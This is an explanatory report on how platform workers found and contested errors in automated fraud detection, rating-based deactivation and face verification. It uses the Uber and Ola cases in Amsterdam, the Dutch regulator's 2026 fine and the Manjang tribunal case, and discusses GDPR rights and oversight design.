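# How people affected by deployed AI systems find and report its errors: evidence from platform workers and users

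## How an affected person comes to detect an algorithm's error

Ride-hailing firms, delivery apps, banks and social media companies use software to decide who may work, what a job pays, who gets a loan and which posts stay online. Some of this software uses machine learning and some applies fixed rules, and the people it affects usually cannot tell which. An affected party is anyone whose treatment depends on such a system's output, whether or not they chose or operate the system. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system and acts on its outputs. Affected parties sometimes discover errors before the deployer or a regulator does, and have exposed them through appeals, complaints, lawsuits, legal demands for their own data, and records pooled with colleagues.

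A ride-hailing driver may discover an error when he cannot log in and finds a notice saying that the company has closed his account for fraud. He knows that he did not commit fraud, but he cannot see why the company thinks he did. Platforms call the temporary or permanent removal of a worker's access deactivation. Several Uber drivers described much the same experience to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled on their case in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, they received a fraud notice, lost a significant part of their income and had no personal contact with the company.

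The driver knows what he actually did on the trips in question, which the company does not. A fraud detector works from traces such as locations, cancellations and payments, and its developers test it against past cases labelled as fraud or not fraud. If those labels come from earlier flags, a driver whom the company wrongly removed last year is labelled a fraudster in the test data, and the error counts as a success. Testing also misses errors that arise in circumstances nobody thought of. Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday algorithm auditing*, argue that many harmful behaviours are hard to anticipate or detect outside real use. They add that hiring crowdworkers to probe a system is of limited help, because crowdworkers carry out structured tasks and do not necessarily resemble the system's users.

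The driver does not know what rule he is accused of breaking. James Farrar, a former Uber driver whose union was suing the company, told Tech Monitor in 2021 that the platform's "fraud probability score" had little to do with criminal fraud and was closer to "a moral calculation of your propensity to obey or break the rules". Farrar was a party to the dispute, but if his description is right, a driver can sincerely deny fraud without answering the charge. The driver also does not know what data the company used. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that drivers in another Dutch case argued that the accusations against them were based on mistaken information. And he does not know how the system treated other drivers, so he cannot tell a one-off mistake from a pattern.

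A driver who is locked out of a platform can't tell from their own case alone which kind of fault is involved. The lockout may come from a malfunction, such as a faulty location signal that made a real trip look fake. It may break a rule, if the law required a person to review the decision and nobody did. Or it may be part of a harmful pattern that the system was not openly meant to produce, such as flagging drivers from one neighbourhood more often than others with the same record.

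### From error to correction

For the driver's knowledge to change the system, several things have to happen after an error occurs. Someone has to notice the error and report it, somebody has to pool that report with others, somebody has to confirm it against the records, and the deployer has to fix it. Information can be lost at any step, starting when the error occurs. If the deployer does not store the data and the score behind a decision, nobody can check that decision later.

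An error is easy to notice when it locks a person out of the app. It is much harder to notice with dynamic pay, where an algorithm sets the price of each trip separately instead of applying a published rate for time and distance. If the system offers a driver £9 for a trip that should have paid £10, the driver sees only the £9 offer. People also rarely look for errors in their own favour, and a driver who cheated without being detected has good reason to keep quiet, so affected people will mostly reveal the errors that hurt them. Even people who notice something odd may not know what to make of it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, cite an earlier study whose participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they did not know how other people had experienced it.

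The person then has to report the error, which takes time, some confidence and a place to send the report. The dismissed Uber drivers who went to court in Amsterdam had received no further explanation and no right to appeal, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Where no formal channel exists, people turn to the press or social media, which favour problems that make a good story. As Dai and colleagues point out, a dull failure that affects a small group of users is unlikely to spread.

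How much a company can learn from error reports depends on the reporting rate, which is the share of people affected by an error who report it, and on how many reports are false alarms, which don't correspond to an error. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly locks out 200 drivers in one city in a month, and 30 of them complain. The reporting rate is 15 per cent. If another 20 complaints come from drivers who did cheat and want their accounts back, 20 of the 50 complaints are false alarms. In a second city, the detector wrongly locks out only 40 drivers, but a union helps them and 30 complain, so the reporting rate is 75 per cent. If 20 cheats complain there too, the company again receives 50 complaints, although the detector made only a fifth as many errors. Of these figures, the company can directly see only the number of complaints.

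Pooling reports also helps with a different problem, which is that drivers don't know about other people's cases. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) starts from the question of how someone who suffers harm can know whether it is an isolated incident or part of a larger pattern of discrimination. People usually can't tell on their own, yet many complaint systems collect reports without combining them. Dai and colleagues contrast two American examples. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Individual customers get answers, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from reading the complaints as a whole, although academics who did so found troubling trends. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, exists to catch side effects that occur more often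 than expected. When doctors began to see heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, the early discussion rested on individual cases. Only a later analysis of the pooled reports showed that the problem appeared to be confined to younger men. How much can be inferred from pooled reports depends on which affected people file them.

The deployer's control of the evidence matters most when an affected person tries to confirm an error. Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that communities who spot a problem with an algorithm often struggle to articulate it or to find concrete evidence. Anton Ekker, the lawyer for the Amsterdam drivers, faced a similar problem when a court told the claimants to specify which information Uber had failed to hand over. He complained to Tech Monitor that a driver can hardly list what he has never seen. Leaving the check to the deployer is also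 unreliable, because a reviewer who sees the same faulty location record that triggered the flag will probably confirm the flag.

The last step is the fix, which can mean correcting one person's case or correcting the system. A company can give one driver his account back and leave the detector unchanged, in which case the next driver with the same faulty signal loses his account too. Whether anyone can push for a change to the system depends on who collected the reports. According to Dai and colleagues, a company that gathers reports about its own system can change it at once but can also ignore the reports, while an outside body cannot change the system and has to rely on publicity or legal pressure. Outsiders may not learn whether they succeeded. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people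 regretted watching, and found that the site's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for them. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm.

### Legal tools for finding out

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data, gives affected people some help with several of these steps. It works unevenly as a tool for auditing algorithms, a purpose it was not designed for.

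Article 15, the right of access, lets a person demand a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them and ask what it uses the data for. This is called an access request, or DSAR. The article's text, in Algolia's *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, also covers the source of any data that the organisation got from somebody else, which could matter a good deal to a driver accused on mistaken information. For certain automated decisions, the organisation must add "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) recounts how an Amsterdam court explained this requirement in March 2021. The court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to disclose the main criteria behind its automatic pay deductions and the role each played, so that drivers could check whether the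 decisions were correct and lawful. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal later held that trade secrecy does not justify withholding information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A driver can use an access request to learn what data the company used and, sometimes, what rule it applied. He learns nothing about other drivers, because the right of access covers only his own data.

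Article 20, on portability, makes it easier to close that gap by entitling people to receive their data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format and to pass it on to another organisation. A thousand drivers' trip records are much easier to combine as spreadsheets than as scanned pages. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 20* explains that the right applies only where the organisation processes the data automatically and on the basis of consent or a contract, and that it covers only data the person provided. The company generates a fraud score itself, so a driver who wants to see it has to rely on Article 15.

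Article 22 generally prohibits solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement. It allows them only where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Contestation, in the broad sense, includes any challenge through an internal appeal, a human review, a regulator or a court.

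Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and it is hard to say which decisions qualify. Gellert and colleagues doubt that it protects a loan applicant whom a bank employee turns down on an AI system's recommendation. European data protection authorities, however, treat a decision as fully automated if employees merely rubber-stamp it. A central dispute in the Amsterdam driver cases was whether Uber's reviewers did more than rubber-stamp decisions. Article 22 also makes it harder to say which complaints are false alarms. The 20 cheats who complained in the example above were wrong to report a malfunction, since the detector caught them correctly. But if the law required a human review and nobody carried one out, their complaints correctly point to a breach of the law.

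Most drivers will not sue a multinational alone. Article 80, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court on their behalf, and to claim compensation where national law allows it. The body must have public-interest aims and be active in data protection. The article does not list access requests among the things such a body may do, so it mattered that the Amsterdam court confirmed in 2021 that Farrar's union could file them for drivers, as Tech Monitor reported. The union planned to gather the results in a data trust, an independent body that looks after data for others.

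These rights can change. The British version of the regulation has diverged from the European one since the United Kingdom left the EU. Turki (2026) explains in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the European Commission has proposed changes that could let employers resist access requests meant to gather evidence for an employment dispute.

The United States has no general federal law that matches these four articles. California gives workers at larger companies a right to see their data, but most American drivers cannot compel a platform to hand over their records, let alone explain a decision. They have to gather evidence from what appears on their own screens. Dan Calacci, who developed tools for this as a doctoral student at MIT, told Tech Monitor that a lone worker who suspects unfair pay has no way even to find out, because collecting the information takes so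 much work.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists met a similar problem when they studied how the US Congress supervises government agencies, which know far more about their own work than legislators do. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators routinely inspect agencies on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, and step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on alarms was a reasonable choice for Congress, though critics saw its infrequent patrols as neglect.

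The distinction applies fairly directly to algorithms. A deployer's tests before release and a regulator's scheduled audits are patrols, while driver appeals and access requests are alarms.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994) observe in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that monitoring directly, as patrols do, takes time and effort and undoes part of the benefit of delegating. Inspectors can therefore examine only a sample, and they will tend to miss rare faults and faults in situations they did not think to test. They would also miss the error in our driver's case, because nothing in the company's records shows that he is innocent.

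Alarms take less work for the overseer, and they come from people who know the facts. But they miss harms that nobody notices and harms to people who do not complain, and some come from people with something to gain. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, considers this credibility problem the main weakness of the fire-alarm argument, because those who sound the alarm are by definition affected by the decision and their reports are not necessarily true. For example, a driver who wants a lost account back will claim to have done nothing wrong, whether or not that is true.

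In Lupia and McCubbins's model, an overseer can learn from a person's report if that person has taken an action that required effort or money, faces a penalty for lying, or is known to want the same thing as the overseer. On a platform, a penalty for proven lies affects only liars, while a confusing appeal form burdens everyone who appeals. The form may reduce false alarms, but it also lowers the reporting rate and filters people by patience more than by honesty.

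An overseer can also use complaints to decide what to inspect. Raji and colleagues suggest a national incident reporting system for algorithms, in which repeated complaints about one algorithm would prompt outside auditors to inspect it. The reporting system's designers would have to correct for differences in people's readiness to report and actively seek out minority perspectives. Otherwise, auditors would keep going to the city with the union and would not reach the 170 drivers in the other city who reported nothing.

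## Uber and Ola drivers removed by fraud detection software

From 2020 onwards, a small group of ride-hailing drivers, most of them British, took Uber and Ola to court in Amsterdam, because both companies controlled their drivers' data from the Netherlands. Some of the drivers had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Others wanted to know how the companies' software rated them, priced their trips and shared out the work. Their backers were the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a British trade union, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit directed by James Farrar that helps workers obtain their data. Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, both former drivers, led the action, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers* (2021). A grant from the Digital Freedom Fund, a European funder, helped to pay for the litigation, according to the fund's *Secret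 algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of "gig workers"*.

### How Uber removed a driver

Uber described its fraud detection procedure to the courts, and *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, outlines it fairly fully. A program called ERAF checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), a study of the case, includes one of Uber's examples. If a driver repeatedly cancelled rides within a short time, the software could flag possible "cancellation fraud", and Uber might then warn the driver and temporarily block the account.

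The flag went to Uber's operational risk team in Krakow, Poland. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account permanently. Under internal protocols, they were to consider facts besides the software's output to confirm or rule out fraud. If both agreed, Uber closed the account, ended its contract with the driver and informed the driver by message that the decision was final.

In an email of 4 August 2020, Uber told one driver that it might also notify the police. The appeal court later quoted the email and added that a fraud allegation could affect a driver's taxi licence.

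Whether this procedure caught the software's mistakes depended on what the two employees did. Suppose a closed road forces a driver to cancel five pickups in an hour. The rule counts five cancellations, but the trip log may not show that the road was closed. A reviewer can learn about the closure by phoning the driver, but reading only the log gives them no more information than the software had.

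### The 2021 rulings

The Amsterdam district court first ruled on 11 March 2021, in a case brought by four removed drivers, and it accepted Uber's account. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the court reasoned that the decision was not automated because two employees had made the final call, so the drivers had no right to learn the logic of the software. But Uber had not told two of the four what it accused them of, and the court ordered it to give those two the personal data behind its decision so they could check whether Uber had used the data correctly and lawfully.

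The court looked at who made the final decision and gave little weight to how they made it. On this reasoning, a company could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule against solely automated decisions, by having an employee approve whatever the software proposed. Vice reported that the drivers' organisations were considering an appeal because they thought the rulings placed too much of the burden of proof on workers. The court had also asked drivers to make their data requests more specific.

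Five weeks later, on 14 April 2021, the same court reached the opposite conclusion about another group of removed drivers. It held that Uber had dismissed them by solely automated means and gave the company a week to restore their accounts. It also ordered Uber to pay €3,536.89 in costs, UK Human Rights Blog reported. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, five of the six drivers were British and one was Dutch.

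This was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not take part. Uber said it had learned of the case only the week before, and called the ruling "automatic and not considered". The company also said it never deactivated an account without a human reviewing the automated decision, according to ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). The judgment gave the six drivers a remedy the four in March did not get, but it is weak evidence of how Uber's process worked because the court heard only the drivers' side.

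### The appeal court's finding of symbolic review

The removed drivers appealed the March ruling, as did the drivers who had asked for data without contesting a removal. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases in May 2022 and gave three judgments on 4 April 2023. One concerned the four removed Uber drivers, one concerned six drivers who had requested data from Uber, and one concerned three Ola drivers.

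Summaries differ on what the appeal court decided about human review. WageIndicator first reports that Uber had failed to show that the review was much more than symbolic, then states under "Ruling" that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. The second statement matches the 2021 decision the drivers were appealing, and probably describes it. Biber, who cites specific paragraphs of the judgment, and BDK Advokati both report that the appeal court found against Uber on this point, though not for every driver.

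The court applied the European data protection authorities' guidelines on rubber-stamping. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note (Metikoš, 2023), explains that these guidelines require the reviewer to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. Pointing to two employees in Krakow was not enough for Uber to meet that standard.

Several pieces of evidence counted against Uber. In its privacy statement, Uber had told users that it made an automated decision when it deactivated people identified as having engaged in fraud. Its messages to the removed drivers were general and mentioned no specific conduct. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side. Uber also had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the Krakow reviewers had, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in Worker Info Exchange's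 *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023).

The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team used a conversation with a temporarily blocked driver to decide whether to make the block permanent. Such figures would have been a fairly direct test of whether reviewers used their own judgment. They probably do if they clear a fair share of the drivers the software flags, but if they clear almost nobody, either the software is very accurate or they are approving its output without much thought. Uber held the records and had a strong reason to produce any that supported its case.

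The court held that Uber had broken Article 22 by making solely automated decisions about drivers 1, 2 and 4, as BDK Advokati numbers them, and had wrongly refused to explain those decisions to them. Driver 3 lost on both points. The court found real human intervention plausible in that case because Uber's message to the driver had described the conduct behind the removal, and nobody disputed that the company had held a personal interview beforehand.

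The court found "insufficient evidence of actual human intervention", which is narrower than finding that the reviewers never thought about a case. Nobody observed the reviewers at work or sampled their files. But the judges expected the company to demonstrate its review rather than the drivers to disprove it. This mattered a great deal because a driver who has never spoken to the reviewers can't say what they did.

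That same spring, an advocate general advising the EU's Court of Justice made another legal argument in an opinion on Schufa, a German credit scoring company. As Biber recounts, the opinion treated a credit score as itself an automated decision if the bank receiving it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, Uber's case would depend on how far the software's flag determined the outcome, and the reviewers would matter less. If two employees nearly always followed the flag, their involvement would not make the decision a human one, whatever protocols they had.

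The appeal court held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of a decision's logic only when the decision is solely automated. Metikoš criticises this reading and contrasts it with a 2020 ruling by the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request although the decision at issue was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company that holds a real interview does not have to explain how its software works. Driver 3 had such an interview. The driver may have had a chance to answer the accusation, but did not learn how the software had produced it, and a faulty rule could go on flagging other people.

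### Ola's hidden scores

Ola drivers asked the company for information about how it allocated trips and about the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" it held on them, according to WageIndicator. The fraud score estimated how likely a driver was to commit fraud. Worker Info Exchange reports that Ola used both the score and the profile in automated decisions about work and fares, and that the court ordered Ola to disclose meaningful information about this use. Drivers were also entitled to see the internal profiles and performance tags attached to them.

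Like an underpaid trip, an error in such a score would be hard for a driver to notice. If Ola's software wrongly rated him as a likely fraudster and offered him fewer trips, he would see only a quiet week, which he might attribute to the weather or to too many other drivers. He would have no reason to appeal, because he would not know that a decision had been made. An access request is one of the few ways he could learn that the score exists.

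The judgment established that drivers had a right to information about the score, but not that any driver's score was wrong or that a high score had cost anyone money.

Ola had also argued that the requests, and the involvement of the union and Worker Info Exchange in them, were an abuse of the drivers' data protection rights, but the court rejected this. If it had agreed, drivers could still have asked for their own data, but a union would have taken a risk by organising the requests and comparing the results. The ruling therefore protected more than the three drivers in the case. The companion judgment on Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers and setting fares in advance also largely favoured the drivers.

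### Trade secrets and the risk of gaming

Uber's main argument for withholding an explanation was that it would reveal trade secrets about how the company fights fraud, which fraudsters could use to get around its controls and competitors could copy.

The concern that disclosure would help fraudsters is partly valid. If a rule flagged any driver who canceled more than six rides in an hour, and Uber published that number, a dishonest driver could cancel six and stop. Rule-based systems are especially vulnerable because drivers who know a threshold can stay within it. Some of the harm from weaker controls would then fall on honest drivers and passengers.

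According to BDK Advokati, the court held that the relevant GDPR exception limits only the right to a copy of personal data, not the separate right to know that an automated decision has taken place. The court also found that Uber had not shown that a complete refusal was proportionate and necessary to protect its secrets. As Metikoš explains, the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information.

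The court also indicated that the companies had to tell a driver which factors they had considered and how much weight each carried "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. For example, Uber could tell a driver that it had closed his account mainly because of repeated cancellations and to a lesser extent because of his location data, without revealing how many cancellations triggered the rule.

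Uber's conduct suggests that this much disclosure is workable. It told driver 3 what behaviour led to the removal, and it described cancellation fraud to the court as an example of what its software looked for, without revealing a threshold in either case. But an explanation at this level may not be enough for an innocent driver to find the mistake. Knowing that cancellations mattered most would help the driver delayed by the closed road only if he also knew which trips Uber had counted. He would need his trip data for that, and the trade-secret exception can limit the copy he gets.

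On 5 October 2023, the district court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the judgment in the case of two drivers, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal, as the union ADCU describes in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had sent the drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the software. It had also argued again that the decisions were not automated.

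By then Uber owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalties, equal to 146 days of non-compliance at €4,000 a day. The judge refused to suspend or cap the penalties because she thought they could give Uber enough incentive to comply. She also said Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its "business and revenue model". Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, also records the finding that Uber had not complied.

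The penalties show that a deployer can delay an explanation even after losing in court. The two drivers had a clear right to an explanation and a court order to enforce it, but six months after the appeal judgment they still did not know why the software had flagged them.

### How often was the software wrong?

The Amsterdam judges found that Uber had broken the rules, because it could not show that anyone had meaningfully reviewed three of the removals and did not explain them. They never had to decide whether the drivers had committed fraud, so the cases do not establish that the software malfunctioned.

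Worker Info Exchange, which supports the drivers, calls the allegations "spurious" and the drivers innocent. That may well be true, and the company's accusations are hard to believe because it did not name any specific conduct. But the organisation took part in the campaign, and the court's findings about procedure do not confirm its claim.

The cases also don't provide an error rate. To calculate one, an investigator would need to know how many drivers the software flagged and check what a random sample of them had actually done. The litigants were drivers who believed that Uber had wronged them, had found a union and were willing to spend years in court. Four such drivers could have come forward whether the software wrongly accused a handful of people or thousands. Uber had figures that would narrow this range, but it published none for its fraud flags. When ITV asked about its separate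 face checks, Uber would not say how often they failed.

The lack of review makes undetected errors more likely. Under the protocols, the Krakow team was supposed to catch cases that the software had wrongly flagged as fraud. If the team mostly approved the flags, Uber had little chance of discovering a bad rule, because the drivers who could have pointed it out received a message saying the decision was final. The error rate could still have been low, but Uber would have had difficulty knowing that.

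### The French complaint and the 2026 fine

While the British drivers were in court, a larger group in France complained to a regulator. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The complaint, which the Ligue added to in 2021, covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the European Union, and its automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform temporarily or permanently.

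Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead in such a case. The French authority therefore passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which opened its investigation in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The French authority still helped analyse the evidence and examine the draft decision.

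In response to the complaint, the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly. Some of the failings affected drivers who were trying to investigate their own cases. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), Uber had provided the notes explaining drivers' data only in English and had answered access requests in a form that was not easily accessible. A French driver who requested his data could therefore receive a file he was unable to interpret. In July 2024 the authority fined Uber another €290 million for unlawfully sending drivers' data to the United States.

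The decision on automated removals came last and carried by far the largest fine, €824,990,000. The authority dated it 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later. Sterling (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that it is the second-largest GDPR fine yet, behind the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. With the two earlier fines, the total is about €1.12 billion.

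The authority examined incidents between 2018 and 2022 and found that the software automatically removed drivers for two reasons. It temporarily suspended a driver's account when it detected possible fraud. It also suspended the account when customers' ratings fell too low, and closed it permanently if they stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

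The French authority said there was a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decision-making. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that "drivers were deactivated without warning."

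In the Amsterdam appeal, the court considered permanent removals for fraud, which the Krakow team was supposed to review. The authority's findings on fraud concern the earlier temporary suspension, which the software imposed by itself. Even a careful human review afterwards would not have made that suspension lawful, and it could not have restored the income an innocent driver lost while waiting.

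The findings on ratings describe a kind of removal that the court cases hardly covered. A driver's average can fall because he drives badly, but also because passengers blame him for a high fare or mark him down for his accent. Software that closes accounts below a certain average does not distinguish between these causes. It may therefore remove a good driver even when it works as designed, and a test for malfunctions would not detect the problem.

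The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that 171 drivers complained but gives no total for those the software suspended or removed. The complaints led to the investigation, but their number is very little help in estimating how many people the practice affected. The summary also doesn't estimate how many suspensions were mistaken. As in Amsterdam, the authority found a breach of the law, and the software's accuracy remains unknown.

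An Uber spokesperson told Reuters that the company strongly disagreed with the decision, considered the fine disproportionate and took drivers' rights seriously. The spokesperson added that Uber's policies included human reviews. Uber has since appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations but does not say when or why. The incidents the authority examined end in 2022, so the fine may have had nothing to do with the change. The French complaint, the investigation and the Amsterdam lawsuits were all under way by 2021, and each could have contributed. Drivers seem to have won a correction to the system as well as a fine against Uber, though it is hard to say which of their efforts produced the correction.

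The fine came about six years after the complaint and more than five years after the Dutch investigation began. A driver whom the software suspended in 2018 would have waited eight years for a regulator to confirm that Uber had broken the law. The fine goes to the state, so the driver would need a separate claim to recover any lost earnings. Worker Info Exchange's international arm has begun a collective claim in the Netherlands over automated pay and trip allocation, according to a court document published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website.

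## Face checks that failed to recognise Uber and Uber Eats workers

A driver who fails Uber's face check is accused of not being the person in his profile photo, and he knows better than anyone at the company whether that is true. This is a simpler accusation than fraud, where the driver often doesn't know what he is supposed to have done.

Uber introduced Real-Time ID Check for British drivers in April 2020. The app regularly asks drivers and couriers for a selfie before they can work. At the time, Uber was trying to keep its London licence, which Transport for London (TfL), the regulator of the city's private hire drivers and operators, had refused to renew in November 2019. Unauthorised drivers had uploaded their photos to other people's accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips, according to TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper*.

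### How a selfie check works

The software turns the selfie into a template, a set of numbers that represents the features of the face. It then calculates a score for how similar this template is to one made from the profile photo. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues explain in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) that the software reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold set in advance. Templates of the same person differ from photo to photo because the lighting, angle and facial hair change, so the threshold has to allow for some difference.

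The software can make a false match, where it accepts photos of two different people as one person, or a false non-match, where it fails to link two photos of the same person. Uber's workers complain of false non-matches. A higher threshold makes these more common and false matches rarer. False matches have led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026).

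Modern systems can keep false non-matches below 1 per cent on the kind of images that governments use, according to Edakoth and colleagues. But even a much lower rate can affect many workers if they are checked often. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 1 genuine selfie in 1,000, and 10,000 workers each take 43 selfies, the number Uber recorded for one courier over seven and a half months. The software would wrongly reject about 430 selfies. If the errors fall at random, each worker has a 4.2 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.999⁴³), so about 420 workers would be wrongly rejected at least once. At an error rate of 1 in 100, each worker's chance rises to 35 per cent. In practice, errors probably cluster on people with poor cameras or old profile photos, so fewer workers would be rejected, but some would be rejected repeatedly.

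If account sharing is rare, most of the people the software rejects will be honest. The drivers' union ADCU and two other groups wrote to London's mayor that TfL had evidence of only 21 drivers sharing access, out of 90,000 analysed. If all 90,000 took one selfie each and the software wrongly rejected 1 in 1,000 honest drivers, it would turn away about 90 honest drivers and at most 21 sharers. The actual number of sharers may well be higher, since TfL could count only those it found.

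Much therefore depends on the people who review the software's rejections. *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2022), a case brought by the courier Pa Edrissa Manjang, sets out the procedure as Uber described it. Workers can choose a computer check or a human one. If the computer finds no match, three reviewers compare the photos, and Uber logs a failure if at least two reject the selfie. Uber asked couriers after a first failure whether they were using a substitute. At the time of Manjang's case, a second failure at any later date led to deactivation, which the courier could appeal.

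If reviewers caught nine in ten of the software's errors, the 430 wrongful rejections above would fall to 43, but they may catch fewer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. An earlier decision shown beside the photos swayed their ratings, whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a 2025 study, found that haste makes this worse, and Uber has said that its review takes less than 25 seconds. But Uber's reviewers also handle selfies from workers who chose a human check, so they may not always know whether the software has rejected a photo.

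### The union cases of 2021

In March 2021 the ADCU and Worker Info Exchange said they had identified seven drivers who lost their jobs and faced licence action from TfL after failing face checks or other identity checks. Worker Info Exchange knew of three licence revocations based only on face checks, according to ADCU's *Uber under pressure over facial recognition checks for drivers*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

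Imran Raja, one of the seven, told ITV News that his family went without his income for three months (*Uber drivers claim they were fired after company's identification software failed*, 2021). Uber restored his account and apologised after the union stepped in, and TfL gave back his licence.

Uber explained two of the seven cases. It said the check had rightly failed one driver because he had held up a photo instead of taking a live selfie. In the other case, apparently Raja's, it admitted that its reviewers had twice failed to match a bearded man to his clean-shaven profile photo. The company could not give details of the other five cases and declined to say how it would prevent such mistakes. Two cases are too few to judge how reliable the union's list was.

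The ADCU asked Microsoft to withdraw the software. Microsoft replied that errors in Uber's human review gave it no grounds to end the licence, especially as Uber had acknowledged the failure and promised to improve. Microsoft thus blamed the reviewers, but they saw the driver's selfie only because the software had failed to match it or because he had chosen a human check.

Fourteen Uber Eats couriers told Wired similar stories that month. Biometric Update's *Uber workers allege flawed face biometrics prompted their firing* reports that one had shaved off his beard for a job interview. Uber gave him 24 hours to provide details of the person supposedly standing in for him.

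An error in Uber's face check could also lead to a driver losing their private hire licence, because Uber has to tell the regulator, Transport for London (TfL), when it dismisses a driver. Without a licence, the driver can't work for a competitor either. In July 2021 a London magistrates' court ordered TfL to restore the licence of a driver who had failed a face check while delivering food. The court found that TfL had relied only on Uber's evidence and had not investigated, according to Computer Weekly's *TfL under fire for relying on Uber facial-verification data in licensing decisions* (2021). The driver's solicitor said the court called TfL's decision "perverse and unreasonable". The court also awarded the driver his costs.

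### Manjang against Uber Eats

Manjang, a black man of African descent, had delivered for Uber Eats since November 2019. On the evening of 30 April 2021, he received an email saying that Uber had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, another message said he had failed a face check. He replied that he had never shared the account, that the algorithm seemed racist, and that the app asked him for photos several times a day.

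The next morning Uber cited "continued mismatches". Manjang asked for a human to look at his photos. A support agent named Ken upheld the removal and told him that Uber would never discriminate.

Uber restored his account on 16 September 2021, after he had begun the conciliation that precedes a tribunal claim, but did not message him about it. His claim, filed on 1 October, included harassment, victimisation and indirect race discrimination, which means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage.

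Uber said in its defence that its software had never rejected Manjang. Its records listed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. Manjang had chosen the automated check 36 times and passed every time. He had chosen human review seven times and failed once, on 1 December 2020. Uber could not re-examine that selfie at first because it was no longer available for privacy reasons. When the company later recovered the photo, it decided that the picture was dark but probably showed Manjang.

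Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) describes the rule behind the removal, which Uber called McFly. The rule closed an account after four "Bounce" events and one past failed face check. A Bounce event was a log-in whose time and place, together with a change of device, suggested that more than one person was using the account. According to Uber, human reviewers misjudged a dark selfie in December, and that failed check counted towards the removal five months later, along with four Bounce events.

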